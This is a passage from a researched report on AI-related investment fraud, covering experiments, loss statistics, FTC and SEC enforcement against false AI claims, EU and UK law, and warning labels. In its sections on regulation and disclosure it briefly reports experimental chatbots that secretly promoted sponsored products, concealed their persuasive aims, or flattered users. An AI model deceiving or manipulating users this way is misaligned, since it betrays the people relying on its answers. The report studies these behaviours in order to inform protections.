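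The OSC reports only the total for the three scams, not the amount each one received. The AI trading post could account for all of the extra $967 or none of it. As an illustration, if the three posts contributed equally, its share would be $322, about 7% of what people put into conventional scams. The true figure could be negative if the mention of AI put some people off.

The label "AI-enhanced" covers scams made with AI and scams that invoke AI. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) mostly treats the 22% as the effect of using generative AI tools, but it also lists "highlighting the promise of AI" among the ways scammers can use those tools. Its press release, *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors*, gives the 22% without describing the posts.

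A better test would change only a few words, such as "our traders" to "our AI", and let people keep their money. If choices varied as much as they did in the Ontario trial, it would need about 1,000 people in each group, twice as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $322.

### Financial knowledge and polished scams

The participants also answered three questions that tested their financial knowledge. Those who got all three right were the hardest to fool with conventional scams, but they lost most of that advantage when the scams were enhanced.

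| Questions answered correctly | Put into conventional scams | Put into AI-enhanced scams | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,104 | $5,789 | 13% |
| 1 | $5,106 | $5,589 | 9% |
| 2 | $4,151 | $5,091 | 23% |
| 3 | $3,930 | $5,379 | 37% |

Similarly, people who already held investments put 30% more into the enhanced scams than into the conventional ones, while people who held none put in 13% more.

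One possible reason is that knowledgeable people treated clumsy writing as a warning sign, and the AI tools removed the clumsy writing. Another is that they found an AI trading algorithm more plausible than novices did. That would fit the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know more about AI are keener on it for tasks that suit a machine, although financial knowledge and knowledge of AI differ. The OSC says its groups were too small for detailed analysis, and the group with no correct answers was especially small, so the pattern needs further research.

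Older participants weren't more susceptible. Those aged 65 or over put less than any other age group into both the conventional scams ($3,865) and the enhanced ones ($5,179), though the differences from some other groups were small. Outside the trial, older people still lose the most. Americans aged 60 or over reported about $3.5 billion of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025. This must be partly because they have more savings to lose, whereas everyone in the trial had $10,000.

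### What the warnings achieved

Inoculation reduced the money put into enhanced scams by $557, or 10%, which reversed a little over half of the increase caused by the enhancement. Inoculated people still put $410 more into scams than people who saw conventional scams without a warning, and their choices were split almost evenly between scams and lawful offers. The share of people who put anything into a scam fell by only 4%, so inoculation seems mostly to have led people to invest less in scams rather than avoid them.

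The browser plug-in reduced the money invested in scams by $1,646, or 31%, and the share of people who invested in any scam by 18%. The researchers decided in advance which posts it would mark and included all three scams. This gave it a large advantage over a real plug-in, which would miss some.

The researchers also had the plug-in wrongly mark one lawful offer in yellow because it had one feature typical of scams. Participants put an average of $5,261 into the two unmarked offers, or about $2,631 each. Subtracting the money in scams from the money in marked offers leaves about $1,057 for the wrongly marked one. Without the plug-in, the lawful offers had averaged $1,557 each. The offers may not have been equally attractive to begin with, but the gap suggests that people treated a missing label as a recommendation. A scam that a real plug-in missed might then attract more money because its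 competitors carried warnings.

The colour of the warning made little difference, with $2,406 going to offers marked red and $2,333 to offers marked yellow. The OSC infers that people react to the presence of a warning more than to how serious it is. If so, a plug-in that marks doubtful cases in yellow could still seriously harm honest sellers.

Both protections reached people within minutes of their decision, since half of the participants finished the whole experiment in five and a half minutes or less. The researchers also tested the protections only on the enhanced scams, so we can't tell whether they would work better or worse against a promise of AI than against an ordinary scam.

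### Putting ".com" in a company's name

Share prices show what people do with real money when a label changes. During the Internet boom of the late 1990s, many companies took names ending in ".com". Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) measured how those companies' share prices reacted in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*.

The measure was the abnormal return, a share's gain beyond what its usual relationship to the market would predict. If a share normally moves in line with the market but rises 10% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return that day is 8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily figures. For the ten days around the announcement of a new ".com" name, it was about 74%.

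The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the Internet. Cooper and colleagues also found no sign that the shares fell back after the announcement. They concluded that "a mere association with the Internet" seemed to be enough to produce the gain.

This is closer to a pure label effect than anything in the Ontario trial, because a company's business hardly changes on the day it announces a new name. But companies choose when to rename themselves, and may do it when investors are already becoming interested. An announcement also draws attention to shares few people were watching, which might raise the price whatever the new name is. And buyers didn't have to believe the name made the company better, since they could buy early and sell to others they expected to be impressed by it.

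The label's value depended on investor sentiment. After Internet shares crashed in mid-2000, companies began to remove ".com" from their names. Rau reports that those companies had cumulative abnormal returns of about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement of the change. Investors had rewarded companies for adding the label, in some cases only a year or two before.

If "AI" works in the same way, promising AI should attract more money while the technology is in fashion and could repel investors after a crash. The persuasive power would come from people's current beliefs about AI, as in the experiments by Kloft and colleagues, where participants expected a sham AI to help them even after reading that it made people perform worse.

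The ".com" result is only partly comparable to trading bots. A ".com" name linked a company to an industry that investors expected to grow. The seller of a trading bot claims that AI produces the profit, and customers pay the seller instead of buying a share that they can resell. The ".com" result applies most directly to the schemes that FINRA warns about, in which promoters exaggerate a small company's AI and sell their own shares once the price has risen, so they need the enthusiasm to last only a few days.

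Researchers could test the word "AI" in the same way by following companies or investment funds that add it to their names. For funds, the best measure would be how much money customers pay in, compared with similar funds that kept their names. Researchers would need to separate funds that changed only their names from those that also began using AI or buying shares in AI companies, since customers of the second group would be responding to a different product.

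### American losses

Loss figures can't show how much less the same criminals would have taken without AI, and they depend on what counts as an AI case.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed 4,356 complaints about AI-related investment fraud in 2025 and reported losses of $632 million. Investment fraud made up 19% of all AI-related complaints but 71% of the losses. Investment fraud of every kind drew 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in reported losses, so the AI cases were about 6% of the complaints and 7% of the losses.

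According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, analysts counted only complaints that mentioned AI. The figures don't separate scams made with AI from scams that invoke it, so the $632 million is not an estimate of what the promise of AI brings in.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some surely don't, because a good fake is hard to notice. But the gap would also exist if most investment scams involved no AI, and its size doesn't show which explanation matters more.

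The category's boundaries are also unclear in other ways. The FBI's report gives two different totals for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. The section on AI lists 7,623 complaints and $659 million in losses, while the section on cryptocurrency lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million.

Victims who mentioned AI lost more on average, about $145,000 per investment complaint compared with $117,000 for the others, a difference of 24%. The similarity to the 22% from the Ontario trial is probably a coincidence. The trial randomly assigned people to see different scams, while the complaints come from people who chose to report a loss and chose what to mention. People who lost more may write longer accounts, and so be more likely to mention AI. A few very large losses could also account for much of the gap between the averages.

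### British reports and surveys

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA (2026), announced in November that a third of adults had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. This figure measures what people suspect, and it covers honest promotions as well as fraudulent ones. "Used AI" could mean that an AI wrote the advert or that the advertised product runs on AI. People also miss AI-written text and sometimes suspect AI where there is none, so the true share could be higher or lower.

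Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* cites regulator figures showing that reports of investment fraud mentioning a suspected use of AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, an increase of nearly 400%. The starting number was small and, as in America, the count includes only cases where victims suspected AI and said so. As deepfakes become better known, more people will suspect them, so reports could rise even if criminals' methods stayed the same. Criminals' greater use of AI probably explains part of such a large rise, but the figures don't measure how many victims were attracted by a promise of AI.

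The average loss in the same announcement, £28,188, covers every victim of investment fraud in 2025/26, with or without AI. Multiplying it by the 956 reports would give about £27 million, but that would be a guess at the losses in AI cases, because the average comes mostly from cases without AI.

In the same survey, 62% of adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI, and 49% thought they could tell whether a recording of a well-known person was fake. Adults under 35 were the most confident, at 74%, and 56% of them believed they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion. Yet only 38% of them would check that a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of people over 65. The Ontario participants were also confident enough to put thousands of pretend dollars into polished scams. Checking the seller's registration would have helped them more than judging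 the quality of the post.

Regulators could make their statistics much more useful by asking victims separately whether the seller claimed that AI would produce the profits and whether they think AI produced the messages, voices or videos. Victims usually know what the seller promised them, but their answers to the second question would still be guesses.

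## Which false claims about AI does the law forbid?

Most countries forbid false claims about AI under the same general rules that forbid false claims about vitamins or used cars. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission applies similar rules to investments. Regulators don't have to show that the word "AI" makes people credulous, so they can act even while experimental results on that question conflict.

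### The American test for deception

In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it makes as a whole. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. It gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures.

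Sellers may exaggerate in ways that nobody takes seriously, which lawyers call puffery, but what counts as puffery depends on the context. One company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe the company's other claims, which were greatly exaggerated. By the same reasoning, "revolutionary AI" might be harmless in an ad for a toothbrush but not in one that promises monthly returns of 60%.

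The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, meaning likely to affect buyers' decisions, since companies rarely pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. This presumption helps regulators in AI cases, because in many experiments an AI label hardly changed what people did. A seller could cite those experiments to rebut the presumption, but most of them tested claims that an AI had written or recommended something. Buyers have much more reason to care about a claim that an AI will earn them money.

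Sellers also need a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. According to the FTC (1984), how much evidence they need depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A seller who cites a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", must have at least that much evidence. Someone who advertises that "an independent AI has checked our returns" would therefore need proof of the check. A claim made without a reasonable basis can be illegal even if it later turns out to be true, although the FTC will often decline to sue in that case.

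This duty makes false claims about AI much easier to pursue, because the FTC can ask for the seller's evidence and doesn't have to test the AI itself.

### The robot lawyer

*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, an FTC complaint, shows how the agency applies these rules. DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The complaint first describes what the advertisements conveyed. The company promised "ironclad" letters tailored to each customer's dispute and warned people against using "iffy" templates. Its website also displayed a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers. The quotation actually came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people publish their own work.

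The FTC read "robot lawyer", together with the other claims, as a promise that the software worked like a human lawyer, applying the relevant law to each customer's situation and avoiding problems such as missed deadlines. On its own, the phrase might pass for a joke. The FTC didn't argue separately in its complaint that the promise mattered to buyers, and it didn't need to, because the promise was about what the product could do.

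DoNotPay had very little evidence for the promise. It hadn't tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and it hadn't hired lawyers to check the documents. The software did use AI, including a connection to ChatGPT, but the company had not trained any of it on a comprehensive and current body of American law. Customers who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase describing what had happened. The chatbot then asked if they had other questions or concerns, gave the same irrelevant reply whatever they wrote, and produced a half-page letter demanding money.

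The FTC brought two charges against DoNotPay. The first alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsupported, so the agency didn't have to prove that the letters were worse than a lawyer's. The second alleged that DoNotPay had falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address, and had advertised some features that were not available.

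DoNotPay truthfully said that it used AI. The FTC objected to the company's claims about what its AI could do, so proving that a product contains AI is not a defence.

DoNotPay settled, and the final order required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim (FTC, 2025). The payment is about what 900 subscribers would pay in a year. California's lawyers' association, the State Bar, had opened its own investigation in November 2021, and two months later the company's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". The phrase was still in the company's app store listings in November 2023.

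### Operation AI Comply and the Rytr reversal

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as one of five in Operation AI Comply. In three of the others, the FTC alleged that sellers of online shops had promised that AI would help customers earn large incomes. For example, Ecommerce Empire Builders charged as much as $35,000 for a ready-made shop and told customers to "skip the guesswork" by using AI.

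In these cases, the main falsehood was about income, and the FTC could have sued even if nobody had mentioned AI. The owner of FBA Machine had earlier sold a similar scheme called Passive Scaling. After customers demanded refunds and sued, he relaunched it as FBA Machine in 2023 and advertised "AI-powered" tools. He evidently thought AI would help sell it, but the FTC doesn't report revenue separately for the two names, so we can't tell whether it did.

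In the fifth case, the FTC argued that Rytr gave people the means to deceive others by selling an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC cancelled that order in December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

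The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it wrote the deceptive material, it sold something inherently deceptive, or it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its product to break the law. The FTC concluded that the facts alleged against Rytr fit none of them. The original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with Rytr's tool.

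The reversal protects companies whose tools might help someone make a scam with AI, but not sellers who lie about AI, because the Rytr case wasn't about what the company had said about its product. The order cites DoNotPay as an example of the cases the FTC will continue to bring. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the Rytr case from the start but voted for the one against DoNotPay.

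DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) calls the result a "dual approach", in which the FTC acts less against AI tools themselves but still acts against deceptive claims about them. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes the same continuity in the case against Growth Cave, which the FTC resolved in January 2026. The table shows three other recent outcomes.

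| Seller | Promise | What the FTC alleged | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops run with AI-powered software | The income rarely, if ever, appeared | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Large earnings for people who bought its AI business licences, with refunds if they failed | The earnings and refund claims were false | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable |
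| Cox Media Group and two smaller firms | AI that targeted adverts using conversations overheard by smart devices | The firms resold email lists bought from data brokers | $930,000 |

Air AI's operators agreed to pay less than 0.3% of the judgment against them because, according to the FTC, they couldn't afford the rest. The settlement, which MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) dates to March 24, also bans them from selling business opportunities, though the ban came too late to help their existing customers.

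The FTC (2026) finalised the Cox Media orders in August. The supposed AI made an ordinary list of email addresses look like a powerful new technology. The buyers were businesses, so such claims evidently don't appeal only to naive consumers.

The FTC also wants to apply the deception test to what chatbots tell their users. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving people if it secretly designed its system to pursue aims other than accuracy. DiResta explains that companies have marketed AI as designed to give the best answer it can, so users reasonably expect it to do so. Unintentional errors by the AI would not necessarily be illegal, and a clear and prominent disclosure could change what users expect. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues would be an obvious target.

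The proposal is controversial because somebody has to decide what counts as accurate. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not make itself "the arbiter of truth". This objection is much stronger for political answers than for hidden advertising, where the FTC would only need to show that somebody had paid for the recommendation.

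### False AI claims to investors

The SEC's first cases over AI washing, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither firm had the AI abilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to CFO Brew (2024).

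The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* says the case involved the Marketing Rule, which governs how investment advisers advertise. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and requires advisers to reasonably believe they could back up their factual claims if the SEC asked. This is similar to the FTC's requirement that companies have evidence for their claims. As in the DoNotPay case, regulators could act on the companies' statements without establishing whether any customer had lost money because of them.

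The cases since then range from small settlements to alleged thefts of more than $100 million.

| Year | Seller | Claim that the SEC called false | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Delphia | AI used client data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| 2024 | Global Predictions | AI produced expert forecasts | $175,000 penalty |
| 2024 | Rimar Capital, its chief executive and a board member | AI carried out automated trading | $310,000 in penalties |
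| 2025 | Presto Automation | AI took drive-through restaurant orders without human help | No penalty |
| 2025 | Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate | AI completed purchases that workers in fact made by hand | More than $42 million raised from investors |
| 2026 | Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro | AI supplied trading signals or traded for customers | More than $15 million in alleged losses |
| 2026 | BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange | AI supplied near-perfect trading signals | More than $130 million allegedly collected |

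The first two cases and the Rimar case involved registered advisers that the SEC could easily find. The 40 Act Blog (2024) notes that the SEC charged individuals as well as companies in the Rimar case. Saniger also faces criminal charges, and Quinn Emanuel titled its analysis of his case "the first real test". Most of the earlier companies settled, so no court had to decide how far someone can exaggerate the AI in a real product before it becomes fraud.

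The SEC also appears to be moving towards larger companies. David Woodcock, its enforcement chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI. These two groups correspond fairly closely to AI-made scams and AI washing.

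A third regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures markets and can pursue fraud involving commodities such as Bitcoin. In a January 2024 customer advisory titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*, it warned that swindlers were using interest in AI to promote bots and trading signals with promises of unreasonably high or guaranteed returns, and that AI can't predict the future or sudden changes in the market.

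The advisory created no new rule, and the CFTC didn't need one to sue. In 2023 it had already won a default judgment of more than $3.4 billion against the South African founder of Mirror Trading International, which claimed to trade with a bot and took at least 29,421 bitcoin from customers. Half of the judgment was restitution, but victims may not receive it if the defendant has spent or hidden the money.

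### Europe and Britain

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive works much like the American test. A seller breaks it by giving false or deceptive information, for instance about what a product can do, if this is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It also allows ordinary exaggeration that nobody takes literally. Authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Some practices, including false claims that a product can cure an illness, are illegal whatever their effect on consumers, so people who sell a fake AI cure cannot defend themselves by arguing that customers didn't care about the AI.

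Italy's competition authority applied these rules to a chatbot in June 2025, when it opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot's answers could contain invented facts. The authority closed the case after the company committed to clearer warnings. Most American cases concern exaggerated claims rather than omissions.

The directive protects only consumers. Businesses that buy something like Cox Media's supposed eavesdropping service would have to rely on a separate directive about misleading advertising. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill many gaps because it mainly regulates AI systems, and a trading bot falsely marketed as AI isn't an AI system.

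Britain replaced its version of the EU consumer rules in April 2025 with similar ones in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. If the AI in the "AI-assisted" computer mice described earlier is only a button that opens a chatbot, their label is literally true, and the authority would have to decide whether the average buyer takes the label to mean that the mouse works better.

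Britain has a rule on investment promotions that avoids such questions. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that invites the public to invest generally commits a crime unless it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the promotion. Since October 2023 this has covered most promotions of crypto assets. A company like BG Wealth would break the law by advertising its signals to British customers without authorisation, even if its AI worked perfectly. Authorised firms must also make their promotions fair, clear and not misleading, so the FCA can act if one exaggerates its AI.

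### Does AI need its own rule?

Regulators have so far managed without a special rule for claims about AI. Every seller in the tables above was accused of something already illegal, and the FTC's requirement that sellers have evidence for their claims applied to the robot lawyer just as it did to a television antenna. Velikodny (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that the SEC can fight AI washing through aggressive enforcement.

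A special rule would also have to define AI. Sellers could escape a narrow definition by calling the same bot "a self-learning algorithm", while a broad definition would cover spreadsheets. Langer and colleagues found that people rated a "computer" about as competent as "artificial intelligence", so changing the word might make a seller's pitch only slightly less persuasive. A rule against unsupported performance claims applies whichever term the seller uses.

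The Rytr case shows how rules can go too far. The FTC had banned a service because some customers might misuse it. In June 2025 the SEC also withdrew a broader rule, proposed in 2023, that would have restricted how brokers and advisers use predictive technology, mainly to address conflicts of interest.

The best argument for a special rule is that "AI-powered" is vague. A company can add a small AI feature to an ordinary product and use the term truthfully, and regulators must then prove that buyers took it to mean more. Regulators could use experiments as evidence. Altay and Gilardi found that people who saw an unexplained "AI-generated" label reacted as if AI had done all the work, and buyers may assume the same about products. But gathering such evidence case by case takes time. A rule could fix the meaning in advance, much as American law does for "organic" food, and let sellers write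 "AI-powered" only when AI performs the function they advertise. That would help most with real companies selling real products, where the exaggeration is often mild and a lawsuit may not be worth the cost.

Claims about AI can also be hard to check, especially modest ones. If a seller claims that a bot wins 98% of its trades, three losses in the first 20 would be strong evidence against the claim, because a bot that good would do so badly less than 1% of the time. If the seller claims only 55%, distinguishing the bot from a coin toss would take roughly 600 to 800 trades, or about three years at one trade per trading day. Sellers must already have evidence for their claims, so the regulator doesn't have to wait that long, but the evidence may be misleading. Someone who tests 100 worthless strategies on old prices should expect about five to pass the usual statistical threshold, and can show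 the regulator only those. A rule that required sellers to report every strategy they had tried, or to have an outsider test the chosen one on new data, would guard against this better than the present duty does. The rule would make just as much sense for trading systems that don't use AI.

Neither improvement would do much against anonymous sellers abroad. The Cryptoaiml defendants are two shell entities, according to Romero, and the SEC sued BG Wealth about six months after its customers began having trouble withdrawing money. People who forge government seals won't obey a new rule about the word "AI". Supporters of a special rule sometimes cite these scams because the losses are so large, but another prohibition would matter least in these cases.

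A licensing rule like Britain's is more useful against them, though it can't bring the money back either. A regulator can show that a promotion is illegal just by checking whether the seller or an approving firm is on a register, which takes minutes and requires no understanding of the AI. American law also requires registration, but BG Wealth claimed to be a type of adviser that was exempt. A fraudster can claim that exemption by filling in a form. This is a weakness in the rules for all investment sellers, and fixing it would probably protect more people than defining AI.

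## Which protections work?

Most lawsuits over false AI claims begin after customers have paid. Protections that work earlier either stop a pitch from reaching people or change what they do when they see it. A protection that does neither can still look successful. For example, people may notice a label, remember it and trust the AI less because of it, but still follow the AI's advice.

### What the EU's disclosure rule requires

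The EU and China both require disclosure of AI use by law. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Businesses that use AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers. Those that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must tell readers, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, people must get this information no later than their first contact with the AI or its output.

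The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Private use is exempt, but someone who regularly makes money from deepfakes counts as a professional, so a scammer who does this has to label them too, though few will.

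Article 50 covers people who use AI, whether or not they mention it, but not people who falsely claim to use it. If the Morocoin adverts had appeared in Europe, their deepfakes of financiers would have needed a label, but their supposedly AI-generated trading signals would not have.

### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its aim

The Commission expects people who know they are talking to an AI to adjust their trust accordingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in the last week of July 2026, just before the rule took effect. An AI label barely changed how far their chatbot moved attitudes (12.6 points out of 100 without it, 13.1 with it). The label appeared on a card before the chat and on a banner during it, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. But they already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

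A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its aim. Attitudes in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the group that saw only the AI label (a difference of 6.8 points, 95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, came up with more counterarguments, and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative.

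The experiment measured opinions about policies, not payments, but it shows that the right disclosure can reduce an AI's influence. How much probably depends on what the disclosure reveals. The card combined three facts, and the most damning may have been the order to conceal the aim, which an honest company's chatbot would not have. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the rate at which people chose promoted books only from 61% to 56%.

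Disclosing an aim also hurts honest persuaders. People who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that admits its chatbot is trying to get people vaccinated would face the same reaction, while a swindler who admits nothing would not. Because such disclosures depend on what the chatbot's owner chooses to report, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be binding and open to audit.

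### Warnings about a flattering AI

A general warning seems to protect people less than seeing the chatbot's instructions does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Above the chat, participants saw either no banner, a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

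The plain AI statement had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning detectably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues see a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them, but their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With the warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 fall in the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.20, so a small effect on that belief is quite possible. Willingness to make amends is better evidence of a gap, since it hardly moved with either warning. In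 any case, warnings with effects this small would not protect many people.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not apply a general warning to themselves. Someone can accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still think it was right about their own quarrel. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed were harder to dismiss because they described what the chatbot was about to do in that conversation. The two experiments also covered different topics, and neither compared a general warning with a specific one.

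### Labels on images, and images without labels

A label on an image can describe how it was made, warn that it may mislead, or do both. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues described earlier, every label reduced belief in misleading posts, and the label that did both reduced it most. Its effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, though the difference could be due to chance. So a second message is worth adding, but people seem to take much of the same meaning from either one.

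The two approaches differ more clearly in their effects on what people said they would do. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered willingness to share a post by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Labels that called the content artificial, manipulated or false all lowered it detectably. In the second experiment, the effects on engagement tended to be smaller, and the "AI-generated" label again had no detectable effect. Participants saw the posts one at a time, and some still said they missed the label at first, so labels may have less effect in a busy feed.

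Platforms can't label every AI image, so people may take the unlabelled ones for real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with images that AI had made or altered. A third of participants saw no labels. For the rest, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label. Participants then judged whether each event had happened.

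Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by nearly the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, possibly because the "Misleading" label came with a line that also mentioned AI. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs, where more belief is an improvement, but not for unlabelled AI images.

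On the study's scale from 0 to 1, labelling a fake reduced belief in it by about 0.09, while belief in unlabelled fakes rose by an estimated 0.011. If both figures held in a real feed, the platform would have to miss about eight fakes for each one it labelled before the harm outweighed the benefit. The rise in belief may be zero, and would probably shrink if people rarely saw labels, but a platform that catches few fakes could come close to that ratio. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and mostly well educated.

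The same problem may apply to warnings about investments. In the Ontario trial, people seemed to treat an offer without a browser warning as a safe one.

### When the seller already advertises the AI

Disclosure rules are designed for cases where someone might hide the use of AI. Scammers who invoke AI make it central to their pitch, so a notice that the product uses AI gives customers no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label made no difference to people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and customers of an "AI trading bot" have even less to learn from one.

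The notice could also help the seller by making the main claim look official. In the Weibo-style experiment described earlier, labeling posts as AI-generated made false claims more believable, though larger Western experiments found the opposite. BG Wealth allegedly put the SEC's seal on its own certificates. A swindler could use an official AI label in the same way, as supposed proof that the AI exists.

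Disclosing that the seller wants to persuade people has a similar weakness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the audience could already see the attempt to persuade, and everybody knows that an advert is trying to sell something. Customers of these scams don't know that the seller has no authorisation, that some of the happy customers in the chat group work for the seller, or that withdrawals will eventually stop. Swindlers won't disclose any of this, so the information has to come from somebody else.

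### Short lessons about fraud

Regulators and charities try to supply some of that information in advance. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested two short lessons on about 2,000 American adults from a panel that recruits by postal address and gives internet access to those without it. A third watched a three-minute video, a third read the same material and a third got no lesson. The lessons covered five sales techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts to make the customer feel obliged.

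Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in three offers. Burke and colleagues had adapted two of the offers from real frauds and copied one from a large US broker. Three months later, half of the people who had received a lesson got the other version of it as a reminder. After six months, everyone rated the old offers and some new ones.

| Lesson | Frauds, same day | Lawful offer, same day | Frauds, after six months | Lawful offers, after six months |
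|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Either, plus a reminder | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

On the day they were given, the lessons reduced interest in the frauds by about 40% and interest in the lawful offer by much less. To measure people's expectations, the researchers had them divide 20 balls, each standing for a 5% chance, among five outcomes ranging from losing most of their money to making a lot. People who had no lesson put the chance of losing money in the frauds at 29%, compared with about 55% among those who had one.

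Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect, but people who had also received a reminder were about 10% less interested in the frauds than people with no lesson, and about equally interested in the lawful offers. Of those who had received the reminder, 53% passed a test on spotting fraud, compared with 43% of people with no lesson.

The reminder narrowed the frauds' lead over the lawful offers from about 1.0 points to 0.6, but people still liked the frauds better, by 5.2 to 4.6. Fraudsters can make promises that honest brokers can't. In a shorter summary of the trial, Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) take the remaining preference as a sign of how much more compelling a fraudulent offer can be.

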